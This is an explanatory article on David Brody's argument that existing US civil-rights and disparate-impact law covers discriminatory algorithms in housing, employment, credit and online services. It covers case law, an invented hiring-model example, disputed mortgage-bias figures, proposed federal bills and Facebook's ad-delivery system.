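# David Brody on disparate impact and applying existing civil-rights law to algorithms

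## Brody's argument and the legal test behind it

David Brody is an American civil-rights lawyer who argues that existing laws against discrimination in housing, employment and credit apply to decisions made by software, even when nobody intended to discriminate. For example, a lender's model may turn down Black applicants more often than white ones even though no one at the lender wanted that result and the data has no field for race. Brody's argument rests largely on disparate impact, the doctrine American law has had for such cases since 1971. Courts developed it in cases about aptitude tests and diploma requirements.

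Early in his career, Brody held two judicial clerkships, a post at the Federal Communications Commission, and a fellowship at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and advocacy group. At the commission he helped write federal privacy rules for broadband internet, according to his staff biography at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (*David Brody*). In 2019 he launched the Digital Justice Initiative at the Lawyers' Committee, a nonprofit that dates from 1963, when President Kennedy asked leading lawyers to join the civil-rights movement. He left in 2025. When EPIC announced on January 2, 2026 that he was joining its board, it said he had gone on sabbatical (EPIC, 2026).

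While working for the Lawyers' Committee, Brody testified twice on privacy bills before US House subcommittees. In *Statement of David Brody*, Brody (2022) said that if a business posts a "Whites Only" sign, "it should not matter whether it is written in ink or pixels." He argued that the discrimination and the harm are the same, and that the legal consequences should be too. Brody (2024), in *Statement of David Brody*, repeated the line and added "words, or code". The 2024 testimony also explains how software comes to discriminate without a sign. Developers typically build these systems from data that reflects generations of segregation and redlining, the practice of denying loans or services to neighborhoods because of who lives there. A model finds correlations in that data and often treats the lasting effects of discrimination as if they were a person's own preferences and traits.

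The sign and the model raise different legal problems. A "Whites Only" notice on a website is an explicit rule, and a court needs no new theory to find it unlawful if a statute covers the business, though Brody says that one does not always do so. Hardly anyone would dispute that part of the argument. The contested part concerns the model, where nobody has announced a rule and possibly nobody intended one.

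### Intent and effect

Disparate treatment, usually called intentional discrimination, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex or religion on which a given law forbids discrimination. Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face, whatever the intent behind it. An employer can justify keeping a requirement that harms one group more if the job really calls for it and no less discriminatory alternative exists, as Burrows (2026) stresses in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Charlotte Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, from 2021 to 2025.

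Companies can use software to commit disparate treatment. The EEOC sued iTutorGroup over an algorithm that automatically rejected applicants because of their age, and the company settled in 2023 for $365,000. But a law that required proof of intent would miss most of the cases Brody has in mind because of how people build models.

Deleting race from a dataset usually does not remove all the information about race, because a correlated data point, such as a ZIP code or the name of a school, can serve as a proxy for it. A search for whatever predicts the outcome tends to find such proxies even when no one is looking for them. In his 2022 testimony to the subcommittee, Brody gave the example of some online sellers that set prices partly by the shopper's distance from a physical store and from competitors' stores. The rule is race-neutral on its face, but Brody said that residents of low-income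 communities of color paid more because they had fewer stores nearby.

Biased training data has a similar effect. Brody also cited a hiring algorithm at Amazon that marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and ranked graduates of two women's colleges lower. A model trained on résumés from a mostly male industry can learn to do this without any engineer intending it. If the model is opaque, even its developers may be unable to explain why it rejected a given applicant, and a plaintiff who examined it for a motive would find only numbers.

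The Supreme Court faced the same difficulty in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had confined its Black workers to the lowest-paid department. When Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law on employment discrimination, took effect, the company began requiring new applicants for the better departments to have a high-school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. White employees who had never met these requirements were already doing the jobs well. The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the company because the requirements excluded Black workers at a far higher rate and had no demonstrated connection to the work. The Court called them "built-in headwinds". Part of the disparity came from the inferior segregated schools that Black North Carolinians had attended, for which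 Duke Power was not responsible. Brody's account of models that perpetuate past segregation closely resembles the facts of *Griggs*, with a model in place of the test.

Disparate-impact doctrine has always depended on statutes. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids only purposeful discrimination. In 1989 the Court made disparate-impact claims under Title VII considerably harder to win, and in 1991 Congress responded by writing the doctrine into Title VII, with what Burrows calls overwhelming majorities in both chambers. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act also covers disparate impact.

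Under *Inclusive Communities*, plaintiffs must meet a "robust causality requirement", so that defendants are not held liable for racial disparities they did not create. This is in some tension with *Griggs*, which matters for algorithms. A lender can argue that its model only reflects differences in income and credit history that society produced, and Duke Power could have argued much the same about its diploma requirement in *Griggs*. The better reading is probably that plaintiffs must trace the disparity to the defendant's rule, but need not show that the defendant caused the underlying inequality. A court hostile to the doctrine could read the requirement more strictly.

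### The three steps

The burden in a disparate-impact case shifts between the parties, starting with the plaintiff, who must show that a specific practice causes a significant disparity. An imbalance in a workforce or loan book is not enough by itself. Brody's 2024 testimony cites a review by the news outlet The Markup of more than two million mortgage applications, in which Black applicants were 80 percent more likely to be rejected than similar white applicants. The public data behind that figure did not include credit scores and pooled many lenders with different systems. The figure would give a plaintiff good reason to investigate a lender, but it would not identify the practice that a court needs to examine.

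If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendant must justify the practice. Burrows gives a non-AI example of a trucking company that rejected women as drivers because of a test it could not show was related to the job. Many of the women had already done similar work successfully. The EEOC secured relief for the women in 2021.

A defendant who justifies the practice can still lose if the plaintiff shows that there is a less discriminatory alternative. This is another practice or model that serves the same legitimate purpose with a smaller disparity.

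The weight of each burden depends on the statute. Title VII is the most explicit. The plaintiff must identify "a particular employment practice", but if the elements of a decision process cannot be separated, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can respond with an alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Title VII reserves compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination, so a plaintiff who wins on impact alone recovers less money.

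The text of the Fair Housing Act contains no such list. *Inclusive Communities* lets a housing provider or lender keep a policy if it can prove that the policy is necessary to achieve a valid interest. This standard is looser than job-relatedness because a landlord or developer may have many kinds of legitimate interest. A 2013 Department of Housing and Urban Development regulation required the plaintiff to prove the alternative but, unlike Title VII, did not require that the defendant refuse it. The department has rewritten its regulation more than once since, but the Court's reading of the statute still stands.

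Of the three areas, credit has the weakest legal basis for disparate-impact claims. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the act covers it. The doctrine rested on Regulation B, the rule that implements the act, which had contained an "effects test" since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Under the official commentary, the test was whether the lender's practice met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably achieve as well. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has deleted the test, effective July 21, 2026. It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*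 (2026). Mortgage lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out. Issuers of credit cards and personal loans largely no longer face that liability, at least under federal law.

### An invented example

In this invented example, an employer uses a model to screen job applicants. The model passes 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 300 of 1,000 Black applicants. The pass rates are 50 and 30 percent, so the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.6.

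Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.6 is well below that threshold. The rule is a rule of thumb from enforcement guidelines and does not bind the courts. The EEOC has moved to rescind its guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

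The ratio also takes no account of luck, so a plaintiff would want a significance test too. Overall, 800 of the 2,000 applicants passed, or 40 percent. If both groups really had that same chance of passing, the gap between two groups of 1,000 would still vary from sample to sample, with a standard error of

√(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.022,

or about 2.2 percentage points. The observed gap is 20 points, roughly nine standard errors, and chance is not a serious explanation. (In a 1977 case the Supreme Court treated gaps of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious.) Had there been only ten applicants in each group, with five and three passing, the ratio would again be 0.6, but the gap would be less than one standard error and would prove very little.

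The employer now has to show that the score predicts job performance. It might compare the scores of people it hired with their later performance reviews, but such a study has two weaknesses. The employer has no reviews for the people it turned away, so it cannot observe how they would have done. The reviews may also be biased, in which case a model can predict them accurately and still be a poor guide to who does the job well. The Supreme Court raised a similar concern in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), where it rejected a company's validation study partly because the study compared test scores with supervisors' vague and subjective rankings.

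Suppose the employer gets past this, and the plaintiff's expert then produces an equally accurate second model that passes 432 white and 368 Black applicants, the same total as before, with a ratio of 0.85. This would be strong evidence of a less discriminatory alternative and ought to be decisive in many cases, though not automatically. The employer could dispute that the two models are equally accurate on next year's applicants, or argue that the second costs much more to run. It could also argue that it never refused the second model because it first heard of it in court, and the law on that point is unsettled. How the expert built the model also matters, because Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race. Retraining the model on better data, or dropping a feature that acted as a proxy for race, is legally much safer than lowering the pass mark for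 Black applicants.

The second model could also be challenged, because its gap of 6.4 points is still almost three standard errors. Clearing the four-fifths benchmark makes a lawsuit less likely but does not make the employer immune.

### Whether the test suits software

The weak point in this test is the defense of business necessity, which Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) could excuse a great deal of algorithmic discrimination. Developers build a predictive model by searching for statistical relationships with some outcome. If the outcome is legitimate, such as staying in a job or repaying a loan, a model that works is almost guaranteed to be related to it because of how it was built. The employer in *Griggs* lost because nobody had checked whether its tests predicted anything. Vendors now check routinely and can present the accuracy figures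 in court. On this view, a model becomes easier to defend as it captures the patterns of an unequal society more accurately.

Ten years later, in the *Stanford Law Review Online* of September 2026, two law professors published *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026). Contrary to the usual worry, they argue that disparate-impact law fits algorithms better than it ever fitted people. A hiring manager may judge two identical résumés differently at different times of day, while a model applies the same criteria every time. Even a chatbot with some randomness built in shows stable patterns over many runs. They cite an experiment in which large language models scored about 361,000 résumés and produced consistent racial and gender disparities.

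A plaintiff challenging a model can also name the model as the specific practice at issue. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class action over 1.5 million claims because thousands of managers had each used their own discretion, which the Court did not consider a common practice. By contrast, a federal court in *Mobley v. Workday* let a nationwide collective action go forward in 2025, describing Workday's AI screening system as a "unified policy." The ruling was preliminary, and the court did not find that the system discriminates.

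As for opacity, Kim and Eisler reply that human judgment was opaque before algorithms were, and that courts designed the doctrine to judge decisions by their results. A plaintiff can run a model on a set of applicants, sort the results by race and measure the gap without understanding how the model works.

This is persuasive about the plaintiff's opening case but seems less so about the objection from accuracy. Kim and Eisler say that a defendant will have to explain why these particular features and weights are necessary, and that a company that cannot interpret its own model will struggle to do so. But one of the authorities they cite on business necessity is *Albemarle*, which concerned validating tests against job performance, and an employer can validate a model that way without being able to interpret it. If courts accept a good validation study, being unable to interpret the model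 will not hurt the defendant much.

Their stronger answer is that alternatives to an algorithm can be tested. An expert can remove a feature, retrain the model and measure the difference, which can't be done with a manager's judgment. For most prediction tasks, many models have similar accuracy, and some will have smaller disparities than others. Kim and Eisler take this point from *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a 2024 article co-written by Barocas. A court may well accept that a model's accuracy gave the employer a reason to use it, but that leaves open whether the employer had a reason to choose it over a similarly accurate model with smaller disparities. The outcome of a well-funded case about an algorithm is likely to depend on this last step of the legal test.

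"Well-funded" is an important qualification. Kim and Eisler acknowledge that there has been no wave of successful cases, which they attribute to a lack of information. Applicants often do not know that an algorithm screened them, or which of several programs in a chain rejected them. Derek Mobley, the plaintiff in the Workday case, applied for more than 100 jobs through the company's platform and was rejected every time, often outside business hours and once in under an hour. Most rejected applicants will have less evidence than that. They also see only their own results, but the first step of the test requires results for all applicants, broken down by race or sex.

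Kim and Eisler propose three remedies. Testers could submit fictitious applications, as housing groups have long done with landlords; employers, lenders and landlords could be required to report outcomes by group; and regulators could be given the right to audit aggregate results. Kim and Eisler present this as a way to activate existing law instead of writing new law, but the distinction is less clear than they suggest, because a legislature or an agency would have to create the reporting requirements and audit rights. Their proposals are close to those of Brody, who asked Congress in 2024 for independent audits and public reporting. He has continued to raise the issue since leaving the Lawyers' Committee, writing in *AI is McDonald's* in February that "we currently lack adequate infrastructure to audit these systems" (Brody, 2026).

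Even when a plaintiff has all the data, the Constitution may limit the remedy. A developer may need to consider race when redesigning a model to correct a disparity, and the Supreme Court has grown steadily more hostile to decisions that do so, most recently in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a case about voting districts. Kim and Eisler concede that a system that exposes disparities could create pressure for remedies that equal protection restricts. They hope that a neutral, automated search for disparities will survive scrutiny better than a human one. No court has yet endorsed that idea, and the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional.

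## What existing law covers and where Brody says it stops

Brody argues that existing law already binds companies that use algorithms, but that it has gaps only new legislation can close. In October 2019 he was one of the lawyers on a brief in *Freedom Watch v. Google*, a case in which a conservative group accused Google, Facebook, Twitter and Apple of discriminating against it. *Brief of Amici Curiae Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law* (Greenbaum, Brody and colleagues, 2019) supported neither party but argued that the District of Columbia's Human Rights Act covers online businesses. Under that reading, a "Whites Only" sign on a website breaks District law just as one on a door does. In 2022 Brody told a House subcommittee that gaps in federal law left people with "little recourse against discriminatory algorithms."

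The testimony and the brief concern different statutes, though a defendant could still quote the testimony against the brief. The District's act covers "establishments dealing with goods or services of any kind," while the federal law on public accommodations covers a short list of businesses. *Discriminatory Denial of Service* (Brody and Bickford, January 2020) contains a conflict that is harder to explain. It concludes that technology companies have a legal duty not to discriminate among their customers online, but in the foreword, the president of the Lawyers' Committee wrote that civil-rights laws "do not protect against discrimination that happens on online platforms."

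A company facing a suit in California could quote that sentence in its brief, but it would probably gain little. Judges interpret the text of the statute, and the Supreme Court has warned against inferring much from bills that Congress never passed. A bill that does pass is riskier, because if Congress expressly banned disparate impact by lenders' algorithms, a bank could argue that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which does not mention disparate impact, had never banned it. A clause preserving existing law would remove most of that risk.

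### Housing, employment and credit

When Brody testified in April 2024, federal agencies agreed with him that existing law applies. Two weeks earlier, the U.S. Department of Justice and other agencies had said in their *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that their legal authorities apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices."

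The Fair Housing Act covers sales, rentals, mortgages, appraisals and brokerage, with exemptions for some small landlords and for some owners who sell without a broker. In 2024 Brody cited the online brokerage Redfin, which offered limited service for homes below a certain price. The National Fair Housing Alliance found that this policy hurt buyers and sellers in communities of color, and Redfin settled the case, which required no new statute, for $4 million in 2022.

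It is less clear whether the act covers a vendor that scores tenants but owns no housing. Two federal trial judges gave different answers in July 2023. In Massachusetts, the judge in *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions* let a claim go ahead against a tenant-screening company, which later settled for about $2.3 million. In Connecticut, a judge held after a trial that another screening company, CoreLogic, was not liable under the act, largely because the landlord controlled the decision.

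Title VII covers unions, employment agencies and employers with at least 15 employees, but it does not protect independent contractors. Brody said in both testimonies that a service could use a discriminatory algorithm to look for workers to recruit, so long as it did not meet the statute's definition of an "employment agency." That definition covers anyone who regularly undertakes, paid or unpaid, to find employees for an employer or jobs for workers. A headhunter plainly fits, but a company that screens applications for employers may not.

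In 2024, the court in *Mobley v. Workday* ruled that Workday was not an employment agency on the facts alleged. But it let the case proceed because Title VII counts an employer's agent as an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated rejecting applicants to Workday's software. At least in that court, the gap is narrower than Brody described. The clearest example of what remains uncovered is probably a service that sells data about potential recruits without finding workers for any particular employer.

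The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to any creditor at every stage of a credit transaction, and its protected characteristics include sex, marital status, religion and age. A company that only calculates scores or shows advertisements is usually not a creditor. Brody gave the example of Google, which once showed payday loan ads to people who searched for phrases such as "I need money to pay my rent." A larger gap opened after he testified, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau deleted its effects test.

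Even proposals to loosen these laws imply that they apply to AI, because firms would not need exemptions from laws that did not cover them. In September 2026, Common Cause and others (2026) wrote to Senate leaders about one such proposal, a section of the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act that would let financial firms obtain exemptions for AI test projects.

### Shops and online services

Brody says federal civil-rights law allows an online retailer to charge women more or refuse to sell to Christians. He cites two statutes and is right about both.

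Section 1981 of title 42 of the US Code, which dates from 1866, gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens. It covers purchases from websites, but it forbids only racial discrimination. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that this includes discrimination by ancestry, so the section protects Jews and Arabs as ethnic groups, but it does not cover discrimination by sex or religion. Plaintiffs must also prove intent, so a pricing model that unintentionally produces a racial disparity does not violate the section.

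Section 2000a, part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, forbids discrimination by race, color, religion or national origin in hotels, restaurants, gas stations, theaters, stadiums and similar places. It does not cover sex discrimination, so a hotel can charge women more without violating it. It also leaves out most shops. A department store with a lunch counter may not turn Christians away, because the lunch counter brings the whole store under the act, but an online store has no lunch counter and is not covered in this way. Courts have also been reluctant to apply the section to the internet. In 2003, a federal court in Virginia held that AOL's chat rooms were not a place of public accommodation.

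Other federal laws place some limits on such a retailer. If it offers credit, it cannot set the terms by sex or religion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge unfair business practices, and in 2022 it used that power against a group of car dealers it accused of charging Black and Latino customers more. Brody's 2022 testimony said such discrimination was legal under "federal law," but the 2024 version says "federal civil rights law," which is easier to defend.

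### What the states cover

State law fills part of this gap. For their 2020 report, Brody and Bickford worked with outside lawyers to review the statutes and case law of all 50 states and the District of Columbia. They covered only general anti-discrimination statutes, not disability laws, and did not review decisions by state civil-rights commissions. They classified each jurisdiction mostly by whether a public accommodation must be a physical place and, where older cases require this, whether a court today would follow those cases.

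| Does the law cover online businesses? (Brody and Bickford, 2020) | States |
|---|---|
| Yes | California, Colorado, New Mexico, New York, Oregon |
| Likely | Arizona, Arkansas, Connecticut, Hawaii, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, Missouri, New Hampshire, North Dakota, Ohio, Oklahoma, South Dakota, Tennessee, Utah, Vermont, West Virginia |
| Unclear | Alaska, Delaware, District of Columbia, Idaho, Illinois, Indiana, Kentucky, Louisiana, Maine, Nebraska, Nevada, Pennsylvania, Washington, Wisconsin, Wyoming |
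| Unlikely | Iowa, Kansas, Maryland, Montana, Rhode Island, South Carolina |
| No | Florida, New Jersey |
| No general law | Alabama, Georgia, Mississippi, North Carolina, Texas, Virginia |

The California entry is well supported. In *White v. Square* (2019), a bankruptcy lawyer challenged an online payment company whose terms excluded his profession, and the state's Supreme Court held that California's Unruh Act applies to online businesses. The Colorado entry relies on what a trial court implied in *303 Creative v. Elenis*, a case about a designer who did not want to make websites for same-sex weddings. The US Supreme Court ruled for the designer in 2023 on free-speech grounds. Colorado can therefore no longer enforce its law against every online service, though the ruling did not exempt online businesses in general.

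The District of Columbia's law has fared worse in court. In May 2020 the federal appeals court in *Freedom Watch* relied on a 1981 decision about a membership club to affirm the ruling that Brody's brief had attacked. Virginia's legislature, by contrast, passed a general public-accommodations law a few months after the report appeared, leaving five states without one.

Brody and Bickford also argue that even a state that requires a physical place could cover online businesses, because every website runs on computers in some building. But that reading would leave the requirement with almost no effect, so a judge who takes it seriously is unlikely to accept the argument.

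The table does not show whether these laws reach disparate impact. California's courts generally require proof of intent under the Unruh Act, except in disability cases. Although the act covers a Silicon Valley company, the company's pricing model could produce an unintended racial disparity without violating it. Brody and Bickford recommend wording to states that would change this by adding a version of the three-step test. They also found that 36 states and the District let individuals sue, while eight states had a statute but no explicit private right of action.

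### Two figures about mortgages

Brody gave Congress two figures about mortgages in 2024, and neither measures quite what he said it did.

The first is The Markup's 80 percent figure for Black applicants, which he described as rejections by algorithms. It comes from *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021), in which Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner analyzed 2019 applications for conventional home-purchase loans, holding constant 17 factors, including income, debt and loan size. Lenders' trade groups objected that the analysis left out credit scores and government-insured loans. The reporters replied that regulators withhold the scores from the public data. This is a fair excuse, but the omission still weakens the figure because average scores differ by race. The data also record the lender's final decision, not what its software recommended, so they cannot show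 that algorithms rejected the applicants.

Federal Reserve economists Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo had access to the confidential data, which include credit scores and the software's recommendations. They reported in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022) that observable risk factors explained most of the racial gaps in denials. The remaining gaps were one to two percentage points, and risk factors missing from the data at least partly explained them.

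This is strong evidence that the 80 percent figure doesn't measure how often lenders treat equal applicants unequally, but it is much weaker evidence against disparate impact. A credit score is a neutral criterion on which groups differ, and controlling for it assumes that lenders may use it. In a disparate-impact case, the lender would have to justify using the score.

Brody's other figure, $250 million to $500 million a year in extra interest paid by Black and Latino borrowers, comes from a 2018 draft by Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse and colleagues at Berkeley. They studied loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The guarantee protects the lender if the borrower defaults, and its price depends on a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios, so two borrowers in the same cell should present the lender with the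 same credit risk. Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher rates, by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On a $300,000 loan, 0.08 points comes to $240 in the first year. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), the published version, puts the total at more than $450 million a year.

However, borrowers can also pay a lender "discount points" up front for a lower rate. In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021), Bhutta and Hizmo found that differences in points offset the racial gaps in rates on federally insured loans, and that lenders offered everyone the same trade-off. The dollar estimate is therefore disputed.

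Brody also said that machine-learning algorithms commonly drive these disparities. The published Berkeley study does not support this, since it found that the gaps at online lenders were similar to or smaller than those at traditional lenders. *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), by Andreas Fuster and colleagues, is better evidence for his concern. It compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from machine learning.

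### What Brody wants Congress to add

Brody asked Congress to ban discriminatory uses of personal data and to make companies test their algorithms. He welcomed the American Privacy Rights Act, a 2024 draft bill that did both, but he called its definition of "covered algorithm" "critically broken" because it would cover "any use of a computer." As an alternative, he recommended the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023), a model bill for Congress. It applies the term only to machine learning, other AI and similarly complex techniques, and only when they affect something consequential, such as a job, a home, a loan or service in a shop.

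Under the model bill, a company first checks whether its system could plausibly cause harm. If not, the company records that finding and needs no audit. Otherwise, before release, it must hire an independent auditor who has not worked on the system and has no financial stake in the company. The developer's audit covers the design, the training data and any search for less discriminatory alternatives. The audit for the deployer, the company that uses the system, covers the data it will put in and the decisions it will make.

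Deployers repeat the check every year. If harm is plausible, an auditor measures the past year's results, including disparities between groups. The developer receives a summary and must consider whether to modify the system. Full reports go to the FTC, and summaries go online. These documents could give plaintiffs much of the evidence they now lack.

The model bill's first check is open to abuse because the company does it alone. A company that finds no plausible harm only has to keep the record for five years. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023 but lets employers decide whether their software is covered. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits.

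In 2022, Brody's main complaint about an earlier privacy bill was its weak private right of action. The bill would have delayed private suits for four years and ruled out punitive damages. People could also have forfeited their rights by leaving a prescribed sentence out of their first letter to the company. In 2024 he said private suits matter especially to communities of color, which historically could not rely on the government to enforce their rights.

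The model bill would give plaintiffs much stronger remedies than the 2022 bill or existing law. Plaintiffs could recover three times their losses or $15,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and companies could not hold them to arbitration agreements signed before the dispute. In the invented hiring example above, the algorithm rejected 700 Black applicants. If a court counted each rejection as a violation, the damages would come to $10.5 million. Under Title VII, a plaintiff who proved only disparate impact could get little more than back pay and an order to change the practice.

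Congress has passed none of these bills. The sponsors of the 2024 privacy bill removed its civil-rights section that June, and a House committee then canceled its vote on the bill. Senator Edward Markey introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024*, which follows much of the model bill closely. It adds age, which the model bill left out, to the protected characteristics and requires companies to send the FTC their findings of no plausible harm. It also defines harm more narrowly, so fewer systems would need an audit.

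That bill expired with the last Congress. Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced it on December 2, 2025, in partnership with the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025), whose president, Damon Hewitt, spoke in its favor. All its sponsors are Democrats. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) shows no action on the Senate bill since its referral to committee that day, and LegiScan shows the same for the House bill.

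### Castro's objection

Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, opposes special rules for algorithms. In 2022 the District of Columbia's council was considering the Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act, which Brody had endorsed in a statement from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Castro (2022), in *Testimony of Daniel Castro*, told the council to enforce and strengthen general civil-rights law instead. He argued that existing laws already prohibit discrimination whether or not a company uses AI, which is half of Brody's position. Castro also said disclosure rules should be the same for human and automated decisions, and that extra burdens on algorithms would discourage tools that can reduce human bias.

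Castro was discussing District law. Existing federal law does not prohibit the discrimination by retailers that Brody described, but Castro's remedy would suit that gap better than the model bill, the Online Civil Rights Act. A retailer can charge women 10 percent more with a line of ordinary code. The act would not cover that code, or a "Whites Only" sign on a web page, because neither involves machine learning or anything similarly complex. The privacy bills might have covered the higher prices, since they banned discriminatory uses of personal data. It would be simpler to amend section 2000a to cover sex discrimination and retailers, both online and offline. Brody and Bickford recommended much the same to the states in 2020.

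Castro's case against audits is weaker. He objected that software vendors cannot report on how each customer uses their products, but the model bill, published the following year, gives developers and deployers separate duties. Enforcing general law more vigorously also does little for applicants who cannot find out that an algorithm rejected them, and it only works if agencies are willing to enforce the law.

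His warning about private suits has held up better. He pointed to Illinois, where people can collect fixed damages for violations of a biometric privacy law. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held, in a case against White Castle, that every scan of a worker's fingerprint could count as a separate violation. The hamburger chain estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. A year later, legislators amended the law to allow each person only one recovery. The model bill allows $15,000 per violation and has no such limit.

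## Discriminatory advertising on Facebook

Civil-rights groups and federal agencies have challenged Facebook for most of the past decade over who sees its advertisements, and Brody led the early work on one of the latest cases. The first complaints concerned advertisers who deliberately excluded people. Later ones concern Facebook's own software, which can produce a racial disparity that no advertiser asked for. Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021, and the same advertising system serves Instagram.

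### How an advertisement reaches a user

An advertiser uploads text and an image, sets a budget and picks an objective, such as clicks or sales. The advertiser then chooses who may be shown the ad, which is called ad targeting. The advertiser can select users by location, interests or demographics, upload a list of specific people, or ask Facebook to find people similar to those on the list.

In 2016 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans by ticking a box. The list-based tools can have a similar result without that option. If a landlord's tenants are mostly white, an audience chosen to resemble them probably will be too.

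The second stage is ad delivery, the platform's own selection, by algorithm, of who within that audience actually sees the ad. Each time a user scrolls to an ad slot, Meta holds an instant auction among the ads whose audience includes that user. The highest bid does not always win. According to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Meta ranks the ads by this formula:

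total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Advertisers generally set only a budget and let Meta bid for them.

Suppose an employer bids $10 per click on a job ad, and Meta predicts that men will click 2 percent of the time and women 1 percent. Leaving ad quality aside, the ad is worth 20 cents in an auction to reach a man and 10 cents in one to reach a woman. If the best rival ad is worth 15 cents for everyone, every man sees the job ad and no woman does. Real predictions vary from person to person, so the split is rarely this complete. But an auction can turn a modest difference in predicted interest into a large difference in who sees a job ad.

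Price can also skew delivery. If other advertisers bid more to reach women, an ad with a small budget will lose more of the auctions for women and be shown more often to men.

### The first audit

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) showed that an ad's budget and content both affect who sees it on Facebook. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. When they targeted identical ads at the same audience with different budgets, men made up over 55 percent of viewers at the lowest budgets and under 45 percent at high ones. Content mattered much more. With the same targeting, a bodybuilding ad could reach an audience that was over 80 percent male, and a cosmetics ad could reach one over 90 percent female.

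Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers inferred it from viewers' regions, which Facebook does report. They uploaded lists of voters in which the Black voters lived in some regions and the white voters in others, so that a viewer's region indicated their race.

Ads for three kinds of jobs had the same target audience but reached different groups of people. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 72 percent white and 90 percent male, ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85 percent female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75 percent Black. Among the housing ads, some reached an audience that was over 72 percent Black, while others reached one that was about 51 percent Black.

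The researchers tested one possible defense, that Facebook merely responds to what users click on. They made stereotypically male and female images more than 98 percent transparent, so that a person saw only a blank white square but software could still read the picture. Delivery still differed according to the hidden image, so users' reactions to the ad could not explain the difference. Facebook was probably classifying images automatically and predicting their appeal.

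Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how skewed a typical job or housing ad is. They also could not tell whether Facebook's model used race or sex as an input. Whether it did matters little for a disparate-impact claim but is the central question for a disparate-treatment claim.

### The 2019 settlement and *Liapes*

In March 2019 Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups. It agreed to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting by age, gender and certain kinds of location. The settlement covered targeting but not most of ad delivery.

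The Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook later that month with "encouraging, enabling, and causing" violations of the Fair Housing Act. Facebook answered that the department had "no evidence" that the company's delivery system created discrimination. Ali and colleagues published their audit in April.

The settlement also left out insurance. Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman, sued Facebook under California's Unruh Act, alleging that her age and gender had kept her from seeing life insurance ads. The trial court dismissed the case. On appeal, the Lawyers' Committee, where Brody then worked, joined the ACLU and Upturn, a nonprofit that had taken part in the 2019 audit, in a brief supporting her. They stressed the insurance industry's long history of discriminating against women and older people, according to the ACLU's *California's Court of Appeals Rules That Meta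 Can't Evade Liability*.

In September 2023 the California Court of Appeal revived the suit. Facebook had relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provides. The court said Facebook had helped create the problem by designing tools that sorted people by age and gender. It compared Facebook to Roommates.com, a housing site that lost its immunity in an earlier case because its own menus invited users to discriminate.

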